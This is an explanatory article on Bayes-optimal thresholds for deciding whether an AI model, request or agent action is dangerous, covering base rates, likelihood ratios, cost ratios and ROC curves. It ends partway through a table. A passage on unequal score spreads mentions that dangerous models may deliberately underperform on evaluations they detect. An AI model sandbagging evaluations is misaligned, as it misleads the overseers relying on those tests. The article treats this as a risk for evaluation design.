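# Bayes-optimal thresholds for judging an AI system dangerous: base rates, likelihood ratios and error costs

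## The decision and its four outcomes

A decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which someone switches from treating a thing as safe to treating it as dangerous. Every consistent yes-or-no judgment on uncertain evidence has one, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The simplest example in AI safety is a developer who has finished testing a new model and must release it or hold it back. The test results are a matter of degree. The model might solve 31 of 80 hacking tasks, for example, or give usable answers to a fifth of the questions on dangerous pathogens. But the developer has only two options in the basic case, where there are no further tests to run and nobody to refer the decision to. A threshold is Bayes-optimal when it gives the lowest expected cost, given the probability of danger before the test and the cost of each kind of mistake.

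The problem is much older than AI. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan collected questions of the same form from many fields, such as whether a cancer is present, whether a suitcase holds explosives, and whether an aircraft is fit to fly. They argued that such judgments share one general process, which deserves study as a discipline.

### Counting the mistakes

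Counting mistakes requires a fixed definition of "dangerous". A developer might count a model as dangerous if it would enable people with no training in biology to make a pathogen that they could not make without it. Under such a criterion, a model is either dangerous or safe, even if nobody knows which. The developer either raises the alarm (treats the model as dangerous) or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from an imagined trial in which a developer tests 50 models whose status it already knows.

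| | Dangerous (25 models) | Safe (25 models) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: 21 | False alarm: 4 |
| **Pass** | Miss: 4 | Correct pass: 21 |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that raise the alarm, 21 of 25, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe models that raise it, 4 of 25, or 16%. Doctors call the hit rate sensitivity, and their term specificity means one minus the false-alarm rate. The bottom row adds no information, since if 84% of the dangerous models raise the alarm, the other 16% do not.

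Neither rate means much without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same counts for an invented memory experiment, in which a participant sees 25 faces from an earlier list and 25 new ones, and calls each "old" or "new". A participant who answers "old" to all 25 old faces may have a perfect memory or no memory at all, and the experimenter can find out which only from the answers to the new faces. Similarly, a filter that blocks every request has a hit rate of 100%. Swets and colleagues reported that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers accepted this.

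The share of correct decisions is no substitute for the two rates, because it can differ between people who tell old faces from new equally well. In the encyclopedia's example, the first participant gets 84% right. A second recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, and so gets 74% right. The standard model assumes that each face produces a memory signal of varying strength, with the same bell-shaped spread for old faces as for new. On that assumption, both participants' figures imply the same separation, written d': the average signal for old faces is two standard deviations above the average for new ones. The second participant just says "old" on a weaker signal. The share of correct decisions is also misleading where danger is rare, because someone who never raises the alarm will be right nearly every time.

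Filling in such a table requires an independent way to find out which cases were dangerous. Doctors can use surgery or autopsy, and inspectors of aircraft metal have to destroy the specimens to be sure where the cracks were. Swets and colleagues warn that the result of the test under evaluation must not be used to determine the true answer, because the test is then partly checked against itself and looks more accurate than it is. AI models add a further difficulty, since a developer that holds a model back after an alarm may never learn whether the alarm was true.

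### Odds and Bayes' rule

Each of the two rates uses only one column of the table, so neither depends on how many dangerous models the trial included. If the developer adds another 25 safe models, the false alarms should rise from 4 to about 8 and the false alarm rate should stay at 16%. The base rate, by contrast, is the share of dangerous cases in the population from which the case comes. It was 25 in 50 in the trial only because the developer chose that mix. If 100 of 10,000 models of the kind now up for release are dangerous, the base rate is 1%.

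Odds put the same fact as a ratio of danger to safety: 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. (To get back from odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.) The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. For an alarm in the trial that is 84% divided by 16%, or 5.25. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

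posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the more familiar version of Bayes' theorem. If D stands for danger, S for safety and e for the evidence, then P(D | e) = P(e | D) × P(D) / P(e), and P(S | e) has the same form with S in place of D. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(e), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, which is often the hardest term to estimate.

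Of the 100 dangerous models, 84 trigger the alarm and 16 pass. Of the 9,900 safe ones, 1,584 trigger the alarm and 8,316 pass. So 84 of the 1,668 alarms are true, or about 5%. The formula gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1/99 times a likelihood ratio of 5.25 gives odds of 0.053, or a probability of 5%. Whether 5% is enough to hold a model back depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, 5% may well be enough.

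People often confuse the 84% and the 5%, which are both conditional probabilities. The 84% is the probability of an alarm given danger, and it describes the test. The 5% is the probability of danger given an alarm, which is what the developer wants to know, and it depends on both the test and the base rate.

Knowing that a score is above the threshold is different evidence from knowing the exact score, and the two likelihood ratios can favour opposite conclusions. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), the magazine version of a longer article, illustrates thresholds with made-up figures for eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. With the threshold at 20, 90% of diseased eyes and 50% of healthy eyes test positive, so a positive result favours disease by 1.8 to 1. But on the curves in the longer article, a reading of exactly 20 is only about half as common in diseased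 eyes as in healthy ones. A doctor who knows the reading but reports only "positive" therefore discards evidence that the eye is less likely to be diseased than the report suggests. A developer who reports only that an AI system failed an evaluation, without giving its score, risks discarding the same kind of evidence.

Some tests, including many classifiers, output a probability directly. That probability already includes a base rate, and Swets and colleagues caution against adjusting for the base rate a second time. The caution holds as long as the population stays the same. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases outputs an 84% probability of danger, the implied likelihood ratio is 5.25, because the prior odds were 1 to 1. In a population where 1% of cases are dangerous, the same evidence supports a probability of 5%.

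### A model, a request, an action

Developers make this kind of judgment about at least three things: a whole model before release, a single request from a user, and a single action by an AI agent (a program built on a model that carries out a task in steps, such as running commands or sending messages). The arithmetic is the same for all three, but the base rates and error costs differ.

A whole model is judged once or a few times. Too few comparable models exist to calculate the base rate from past cases, so it has to be estimated, and informed people can disagree widely about it. A miss puts everyone the model's users can harm at risk for as long as the model stays available, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them. A false alarm delays the model, so the developer loses revenue and the public loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

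An operator receives enough requests to estimate the base rate by having people read a random sample, though a very low rate requires a very large sample. A miss gives one user one harmful answer, while a false alarm turns away one legitimate user, who can rephrase or go elsewhere. The harm from a miss depends on the model behind the filter. If the model can't provide useful information about pathogens, answering a question about them does little damage. The verdict on the model therefore changes the error costs for filtering its requests.

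For an agent's actions, the base rate depends on the task and the agent's permissions as well as on the model. The cost of a miss depends largely on whether the action can be undone, so missing a harmful wire transfer abroad is far worse than missing the deletion of a scratch file. A single false alarm has a low cost because it only pauses the job until someone checks it. A false-alarm rate of 1% would be excellent for a test that runs once per model, but an agent's job has many steps. If a monitor with that rate checks 200 safe actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the alarms are independent.

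HIV tests kept the thresholds that manufacturers had set for screening donated blood even after doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues point out that throwing away a pint of clean blood does much less harm than sending a frightened, uninfected person for more tests. The populations differed even more than the consequences of a false alarm did. Their longer article estimates that 30 in 100,000 low-risk blood donors carried the virus, compared with 45,000 in 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. One of the tests had a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 18.4. If those rates held in both groups, the probability of infection after a positive result was about 0.5% for the donor and 94% for the clinic visitor.

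### Where the theory came from

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two errors in testing a hypothesis, rejecting it when it is true and retaining it when it is false. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, match these errors to false alarms and misses. Abraham Wald's theory of decision functions, which he set out in a 1950 book, added explicit losses. It treated a statistical procedure as a rule for choosing what to do, which statisticians could judge by its expected loss. Engineers had meanwhile met the problem in radar and sonar. According to Ashby and Wenger, the words "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" appear to come from wartime questions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) gave the problem a general form, in which an observer receives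 a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and has to decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The paper works out what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out. The ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate, may be later than the wartime radar work that popular accounts often credit for it. A blog post, *roc history*, reports that a 1947 radar study often cited for the curve contains no such plot, while the 1954 paper discusses it.

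Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. There, as Acoustics Today (2021) recounts, Wilson Tanner applied their work on ideal detectors to human perception, and John Swets and David Green developed it into a general account of how people detect faint stimuli. Green and Swets's textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, followed in 1966. According to Swets and colleagues, influential medical books promoted the formula for the optimal threshold from 1968 on, and forecasters serving commercial clients had adopted it by the mid-1970s. In a 1970s study of materials testing, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy varied considerably from base to base, but Swets and colleagues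 also took the spread as a sign that nobody controlled the technicians' thresholds. A quarter of a century later, they had seen no publication suggesting that the field had responded.

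## Deriving the optimal threshold

Suppose a developer has tested a model and now puts the probability that it is dangerous at p. If the developer raises the alarm, the outcome is a hit with probability p and a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If it passes the model, the outcome is a miss with probability p and a correct pass with probability 1 − p. With C standing for the cost of an outcome, the two options have these expected costs:

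expected cost of alarm = p × C(hit) + (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

expected cost of pass = p × C(miss) + (1 − p) × C(correct pass)

The developer should choose whichever is lower. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other, the alarm is cheaper when

p × [C(miss) − C(hit)] > (1 − p) × [C(false alarm) − C(correct pass)]

The left side is what the developer can expect to save by raising the alarm, and the right side is what it can expect to waste. Both brackets are positive if the wrong decision costs more than the right one for both dangerous and safe models. Elkan calls these two requirements the "reasonableness" conditions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If an alarm did no good for a dangerous model and did harm for a safe one, the developer should pass every model and would not need a test.

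Dividing both sides by 1 − p and by the bracket on the left turns the condition into one about odds:

p / (1 − p) > [C(false alarm) − C(correct pass)] / [C(miss) − C(hit)] = 1 / K

K is the cost ratio: the extra cost of a miss over a hit, divided by the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct pass. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds on the left equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Dividing by the prior odds gives the rule for the evidence itself:

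likelihood ratio > [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [C(false alarm) − C(correct pass)] / [C(miss) − C(hit)]

The right side is the likelihood-ratio threshold. It equals 1 divided by the product of K and the prior odds of danger, so a higher prior or a higher cost of a miss lowers it, and doubling either the prior odds or K halves it. When the likelihood ratio equals the threshold, the two options have the same expected cost.

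*Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) gets the same result by designing the whole policy in advance. Before running the test, the developer lists the scores that will raise the alarm. The average cost of this policy is a sum (strictly, an integral) over all possible scores, and each score's contribution depends only on whether that score is on the list. The average cost is therefore lowest when the developer chooses the option with the lower expected cost for each score separately. So minimising expected cost case by case also gives the lowest average cost that any policy based on the same scores can achieve. Two test results with the same likelihood ratio therefore call for the same decision, even if they look very different.

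### Where the prior goes

Odds of 1 to K correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + K), so the rule is equivalent to raising the alarm when the posterior probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + K), the action probability. This threshold doesn't include the prior because the posterior probability already accounts for it. A likelihood ratio describes only the evidence, so a threshold on the likelihood ratio has to include the prior.

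If false alarms and misses are equally bad, K is 1 and the action probability is 50%. If false alarms are worse, the action probability is higher. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for a system that either keeps a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence or routes it out of sequence. In the paper's main results, wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the system keeps a kidney in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

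The action probability depends only on costs, so it is the same in any population with the same costs, but the likelihood-ratio threshold also depends on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, illustrate this with tuberculosis. They use a cost ratio of 400, taken from a 1971 study of how physicians valued correct and mistaken diagnoses, and assume for comparison that it applies in three places. The action probability is then 1 in 401, or 0.25%, in all three. The likelihood-ratio threshold is 5.0 in the United States, where they put the prevalence at 50 per 100,000, 2.1 in Romania, with about 118 per 100,000, and 0.28 in the Lusaka province of Zambia, with 870 per 100,000. For a test with a separation d' of 1, the optimal threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% in the United States and 78% in Lusaka.

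A threshold below 1 means raising the alarm is right even when the evidence mildly favours safety. This happens whenever the prior probability is above the action probability, as it is in Lusaka (0.87% against 0.25%). Without a test, the better choice there is to treat everyone as infected, so the test is useful only because it can clear people. In the United States, the better choice without a test is to treat nobody, so the test is useful because it can pick out people who are ill. Likewise, an AI developer that would release an untested model needs evidence of danger to change that decision, while one that would hold the model back needs evidence of safety.

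### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of models of some kind are dangerous, and that a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 50 and a correct decision costs nothing. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 99, so the likelihood-ratio threshold is 99/50, or 1.98. The action probability is 1/51, or 1.96%. The two figures look alike only because the prior is 1%. An alarm in the trial of 50 models has a likelihood ratio of 5.25 and gives a posterior probability of about 5%. Both exceed their thresholds, so a developer that knows only that the alarm went off should hold the model back.

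A developer that knows the score can do better. Suppose that scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe models and on 2 for dangerous ones, so that d' = 2. The likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the safe curve:

exp(−(x − d')² / 2) / exp(−x² / 2) = exp(d'x − d'² / 2)

This rises steadily with x, so a threshold on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the score. Setting the expression equal to the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives

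cutoff = d' / 2 + ln(threshold) / d'

The cutoff here is 1 + 0.683/2, or 1.34. About 9% of safe models and about 74.5% of dangerous ones score above it.

Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that the effects of the prior and the costs on the cutoff add up because the formula uses a logarithm. If danger and safety were equally likely and the errors equally bad, the best cutoff would be 1, halfway between the two means. The rarity of danger moves it up by ln(99)/2, or 2.30, and the cost of a miss moves it down by ln(50)/2, or 1.96. Landy describes baggage screeners and radiologists as facing the same difficulty, since weapons and tumours are rare but terrible to miss. In experiments with unequal priors or payoffs, people working without calculation typically move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough.

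The table compares five policies for 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 100 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always alarm | 0 | 9,900 | 0.990 |
| Cutoff at 1.00 | 16 | 1,571 | 0.236 |
| Cutoff at 1.34 | 26 | 890 | 0.217 |
| Cutoff at 1.70 | 38 | 441 | 0.235 |

The best cutoff has an expected error cost of about 0.22 per model, less than half that of ignoring the test and passing every model. It lets through a quarter of the dangerous models. A lower cutoff would catch more of them, but at these error costs the additional false alarms would outweigh the benefit. For instance, a model with a score of 1.2 would have raised the alarm in the trial, where the cutoff was 1, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.49, so the developer should pass it.

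Moving the cutoff by a third of a standard deviation in either direction barely changes the expected cost. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, show that this is typical of such problems, and remark that researchers have rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times. It dismayed them because people who are paid for good decisions lose little money by using a poor cutoff. For a developer it is good news, because K and the prior are hard to estimate. In the example, overestimating or underestimating K by a factor of two raises the expected cost by less than a tenth. But underestimating K by a factor of ten raises it to 0.35 per model, and overestimating K by the same factor raises it to 0.44.

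### Only cost differences count

The worked example sets the cost of correct decisions at zero, but correct decisions often have costs too. Kaivanto and Steel report a 1991 estimate for diagnosing lead poisoning, in which a missed case cost $6,159 and a false alarm cost $168, a ratio of 37. But a correctly diagnosed case still cost $4,361, and correctly clearing a healthy patient cost $63. An alarm therefore saved $1,798 if the patient was poisoned and wasted $105 if the patient was healthy, so K was only 17. The action probability was 5.5%, about twice what the error costs alone would imply.

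An extreme case is a disease with no effective treatment. If diagnosis hardly changes what happens to the patient, a hit turns out nearly as badly as a miss and K is small, however severe the disease. Similarly, there is little reason to raise an alarm that cannot avert the danger. Suppose that a rival has already published a model with the same abilities, and that 90% of the harm would happen whether or not the developer released its own. In the worked example, K then falls from 50 to 5, the likelihood-ratio threshold rises from 1.98 to 19.8, and the action probability rises to about 17%. This result depends on a claim about what others will do, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to exaggerate that claim.

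The alternative to the risky option may have dangers of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares the two options for an AI system that makes predictions. The guardrail withholds a prediction when giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount relative to withholding it. A prediction that doesn't change the probability of a grave danger doesn't trigger the guardrail. The paper adds that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky. For example, an AI agent that stops halfway through a database migration may do more damage than one that finishes.

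Measuring all four costs from the same starting point also helps avoid counting a gain or loss twice. Elkan criticises the cost table published with a data set of German loan applicants. It gave a cost of 5 for lending to someone who would default, 1 for refusing someone who would repay, and 0 for both correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. The table should instead record the profit of 1 as a gain from lending to someone who would repay. This correction changes the bank's total costs but leaves K at 5, because the difference between refusing and accepting someone who would repay is still 1. Counting the profit both as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending would cut K to 2.5. A developer would make the same mistake if it counted the same revenue as a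 cost of holding back a safe model and as a benefit of releasing it.

K can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, refusing a transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, but a $1,000 transaction when it exceeds about 4%. An operator that supervises an AI agent's payments has the same reason to lower the probability at which it acts as the sums get larger.

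### The premises

The derivation assumes that there are two possible states and two actions, that the likelihoods are known, and that all the costs can be measured on one scale. It also assumes that the aim is to minimise expected cost, and that today's decision doesn't affect later ones. People have reasonable objections to each assumption.

A stated harm criterion divides models precisely into dangerous and safe ones, but the dangerous ones can still differ enormously in severity. The cost of a miss is then an average over those models. A single K works as long as the evidence doesn't indicate how bad the danger is. If very high scores come mainly from the worst models, K rises with the score, and a developer that uses one average value will be too lenient with the highest-scoring models. The developer can fix this by using more than two states. In Elkan's general formula, which includes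 the two-state rule as a special case, the developer multiplies the cost of an action in each state by the probability of that state, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

Developers can also release a model to a few trusted users, add a filter, run another test or ask a reviewer. The same expected-loss calculation works for any number of options, and a developer can drop any option whose loss is at least as high as some other option's in every state. A single threshold is no longer enough, because a limited release, for example, may be better than both a full release and a hold over a range of middling probabilities. The threshold for two actions still marks the probability at which the developer would switch between them if they were the only two left.

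The assumption of known likelihoods is much harder to satisfy for AI models than for diseases. Nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous, and the likelihoods are not fixed properties of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the harm rate in an evaluation also depends on how the testers elicit harmful behaviour, how they score it, what threat they consider and how they sample. A likelihood ratio measured with one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another. If a classifier outputs a probability directly, it must instead be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases to which it assigns a 90% probability should turn out as predicted.

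*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the cost of poor calibration in models that either act automatically or send an item to a reviewer. A wrong action costs 10 and a review costs 1, so a review saves 9 when the action would have been wrong and wastes 1 when it would have been right. K is therefore 9, and the model should act only if it is at least 90% sure. For one model, Jev, this threshold resulted in a cost of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to past results. For a multilingual version of another model, Laya, the cost was 0.99. Rescaling all its confidence scores by one common factor reduced this to 0.79.

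Fitting the threshold to past results avoids some of these problems, but it can be unreliable when those results contain few errors. When a wrong action was set to cost 100 times as much as a review, a fine-tuned version of Laya had an average cost per item of 0.90 with the fitted threshold and 0.59 with the theoretical one. The fitted threshold did worse because it depended on a handful of errors.

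*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), however, examines models that carry out an action when the predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a fixed limit. It points out that an error in a probability matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit, so average accuracy doesn't determine the loss from the decisions. In the worked example, a developer that estimates a 20% probability of danger when the true figure is 60% will raise the alarm either way. But if it estimates 1.5% when the true figure is 3%, it will pass a model that it should have held back, which raises its expected loss by about half the loss from a false alarm. A developer with limited time should therefore put most of its effort into getting probabilities near 2% right.

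Putting both errors on one scale can seem impossible, or even offensive, when one leads to deaths and the other to lost revenue, and the theory doesn't solve this problem. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a report on aviation security, calls the acceptable tradeoff between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment", which people have to make before the calculation can start. Kaivanto and Steel note that applied studies usually express costs in money, and that putting a monetary value on years of healthy life requires a separate and difficult investigation. But the only cost information the rule requires is K, the number of safe models the developer would be willing to hold back to stop one dangerous one. It doesn't require a monetary or absolute value for either error. A developer that refuses to choose K still has to set a threshold, and so still accepts some number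 of false alarms for each miss it avoids.

Winterfeldt and Edwards argue that expected cost can guide a single decision, such as whether to release a model, because a decision strategy is by definition something that people apply more than once, and the conditions don't have to be the same each time. They call the objection that a long-run average only makes sense for repeated decisions "an antique fallacy". A developer applies a strategy repeatedly in this sense when it judges thousands of requests, many agent actions and a few models by the same principle. Their argument is weaker when K is very large, because one miss could be so bad that few further decisions would follow.

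Others accept averages but want to give bad outcomes extra weight. They can do this by increasing the cost of a miss, if they can say by how much. A developer can also give up expected cost altogether. If it has no usable prior, for example, it can fix the false-alarm rate in advance and accept whatever hit rate results. The likelihood ratio is still the right way to rank the evidence. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a rule based on it gives the highest possible hit rate for any given false-alarm rate and the lowest expected cost for any pair of error costs. People who disagree about the aim can therefore agree on which results are most worrying, even if they put the threshold in different places.

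The assumption that a decision has no effect on later ones often fails too. A developer that holds a model back gives up what it would have learned from seeing how people use it. Kaivanto and Steel raise a related problem in science, where one more experiment on a well-studied hypothesis may have less impact than the first, so the costs of an error change as tests accumulate. The developer can include predictable effects like these in the four costs, for example by counting the lost information as part of the cost of an alarm. Adjusting the costs isn't enough if the threshold changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. Once attackers learn which requests a filter blocks, they will word their requests differently. The old likelihood ratios are then out of date, and the operator has to measure them again.

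### When a higher score is not always worse

The cutoff formula assumes that the scores of dangerous and safe models are equally spread out. Suppose instead that the dangerous scores in the worked example have a standard deviation of 2, and nothing else changes. The likelihood ratio now falls until the score reaches about −0.7, then rises. It exceeds 1.98 for scores above 1.67 and also for scores below −3.00, because the wider dangerous curve is higher at both extremes. The best policy therefore has two cutoffs, and raises the alarm for high scores and for scores so low that safe models almost never get them. Dangerous AI models could plausibly score that low because, as Kaur notes, models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect.

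The lower cutoff hardly matters in this example because only 0.6% of dangerous models score below −3.00, and catching them reduces the expected cost by about 0.002 per model. The cutoff would matter much more if many dangerous models underperformed on purpose.

Suppose that the dangerous scores are less spread out than the safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer should then raise the alarm only for scores between 1.33 and 4.00. Scores above 4.00 are so improbable for a dangerous model that they are more likely to come from a safe one. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the threshold for the likelihood ratio would be 99. The developer should then pass every model, because the ratio never exceeds about 29. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* describes the same possibility for normal scores and a single cutoff. The best cutoff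 can be infinite, which means ignoring the test.

The ROC curve shows whether a single cutoff is enough. Ashby and Wenger prove that the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding score. The likelihood ratio therefore rises steadily with the score exactly when the curve gets flatter all the way from left to right. If the scores are normal with unequal spreads, the curve has a "hook" near one end, where it dips below the diagonal that represents guessing. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating diagnostic ratings, cites a finding that such hooks do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data sets. That supports using a single cutoff in medicine, but AI models, unlike tumours, may deliberately underperform. A developer that suspects this should check the low scores separately.

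## Choosing a point on the ROC curve

A developer that sets a cutoff chooses one pair of rates from all the pairs its test can produce. The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. In the worked example, the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that no model exceeds it and both rates are zero. As the cutoff falls, the curve moves towards the top right corner, where every model raises the alarm. The table shows four points between these corners.

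| Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope of the curve | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 20.1 | 0.352 |
| 1.34 | 9.0% | 74.5% | 1.98 | 0.217 |
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 1.00 | 0.236 |
| 0.00 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 0.14 | 0.506 |

Ashby and Wenger proved that the slope of the ROC curve at each point is the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff. For example, if the developer lowers the cutoff from 1.34 to 1.24, it catches another 3.1% of the dangerous models and flags another 1.7% of the safe ones. The average slope between the two points is therefore about 1.8, which lies between the likelihood ratios at the two cutoffs, 1.97 and 1.62. The smaller the step, the closer these three numbers are to each other. Swets and colleagues measure a threshold's strictness by the slope, and report that the thresholds people adopt in practice range from about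 5 to about 1/5 on this measure.

### Lines of equal cost

In the worked example, the expected cost per model is

0.5 × (1 − hit rate) + 0.99 × false-alarm rate

The 0.5 is the prior of 1% times the cost of a miss, 50, and the 0.99 is the share of safe models. Anywhere on the graph, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds as much expected cost as raising the hit rate by 1.98 points removes. Points with the same expected cost therefore lie on a line with a slope of 1.98, and lines nearer the top left corner represent lower costs. In general, the slope of these lines is the likelihood-ratio threshold.

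The best point is where the curve touches the lowest-cost line that reaches it. To the left of that point, the curve is steeper than the line, so lowering the cutoff gains more in hits than it loses in false alarms. To the right, the opposite is true. In the example, the two slopes match at a cutoff of 1.34. The line through that point meets the left edge of the graph at a hit rate of 57%, so a test that caught 57% of dangerous models with no false alarms would have the same expected cost as the test at this cutoff.

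Every point on the line through the bottom left corner has a cost of 0.5, the same as passing every model untested. A cutoff of 0 catches nearly 98% of the dangerous models, but it falls just below this line, so the developer would do slightly better without the test.

In Kaivanto and Steel's tuberculosis example, the three populations differ only in base rate, so a single ROC curve (for a separation of 1) meets cost lines with three different slopes.

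| Population | Slope of the cost lines | Best false-alarm rate | Hit rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.0 | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania | 2.1 | 10.3% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

(Solving the cutoff formula exactly gives false-alarm rates of 1.7%, 10.5% and 77.5%.) In the United States, the best use of this test misses six out of seven infected people and lowers the expected cost by only about 5% compared with treating nobody. A weak test can't justify moving far from the decision one would make without it. The best point may also differ between groups within a country. Kaivanto and Steel note that most Romanian cases are concentrated in particular groups, so the national prevalence overstates the risk for most Romanians, and their best false-alarm rate is lower than 10.3%.

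All three slopes also depend on what the cost ratio includes. The ratio comes from a 1971 study whose questions covered the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient, to society, and to the physician's self-esteem, reputation and fee. Leaving out the physician's interests could change all three slopes. A developer that estimates K for its own model has to decide whether to include its own reputation.

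Improving a test can change its best false-alarm rate even when the costs and the base rate stay the same. In Kaivanto and Steel's lead-poisoning example, 12% of those tested are poisoned and the cost lines have a slope of 0.43. The best false-alarm rate is 64% for a test with a separation of 1, 28% for a separation of 2, and 11% for a separation of 3. A developer that improves an evaluation but keeps the old false-alarm rate therefore loses part of the benefit.

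### Area under the curve and Youden's index

People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, or AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When both sets of scores are normal with the same spread, the AUC depends only on their separation, d', and is 0.76 when d' is 1 and 0.92 when d' is 2.

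Swets and colleagues favour the area under the ROC curve as a measure of accuracy because it doesn't change when the threshold moves. For the same reason, it can't help anyone choose a threshold. All four cutoffs in the first table belong to a curve with an area of 0.92, yet the worst has more than twice the expected cost of the best. Swets and colleagues describe a similar choice in mammography, between a strict threshold that finds 80% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 20% and a lenient one that finds 95% with a false-alarm rate of 50%. Both points lie on almost the same curve. The lenient threshold raises the hit rate by 15 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 30, so it is better only if the cost lines have a slope below 0.5.

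W. J. Youden proposed his index, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test. The usual advice is to choose the threshold that maximizes it. On a smooth ROC curve, this is the point where the slope is 1, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1. That threshold is right only if the prior odds of danger times K equal 1, where K is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. With a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad.

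In the worked example the mistake matters little, because K is 50 and the best cutoff is not far away. It matters a lot in the tuberculosis example. Youden's index ignores prevalence, so it gives a false-alarm rate of 31% in all three populations. In the United States this nearly doubles the expected loss compared with the best cutoff, and makes testing much worse than treating nobody.

### Comparing tests

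A test whose ROC curve is above another's everywhere is better for every prior and every cost ratio. In a mammography study described by Swets and colleagues, six general radiologists read X-rays first in their usual way and later with a checklist and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. The aids raised the whole curve. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%. In 1,000 patients of whom 32% had cancer, the first option would find 42 more cancers and the second would raise 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues add that a less invasive biopsy technique later made false alarms less costly, which may have led radiologists to use a more lenient threshold.

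Curves that cross are harder to compare. Suppose a second test gives safe models the same scores as the test in the worked example, but spreads dangerous models' scores more widely around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 2. The area under the curve is 0.92 for the original test and 0.81 for the second. The curves cross where both tests catch half the dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the original test catches 76% of dangerous models and the second catches 64%. At 1%, the original catches 37% and the second catches 44%.

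The better test therefore depends on the prior and the costs. When K is 50, the lowest expected cost is 0.22 per model with the original test and 0.26 with the wider one. When K is 5, the figures are 0.041 and 0.035, so the wider test is better despite its smaller area. A leaderboard that ranks danger tests by area could put the wrong one first for a developer that can tolerate very few false alarms.

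### Curves drawn from real data

An ROC curve based on real results is a series of separate points, some of which may be useless. For example, evaluators might grade 100 dangerous and 100 safe models by how worrying their behaviour is.

| Grade | Dangerous models | Safe models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
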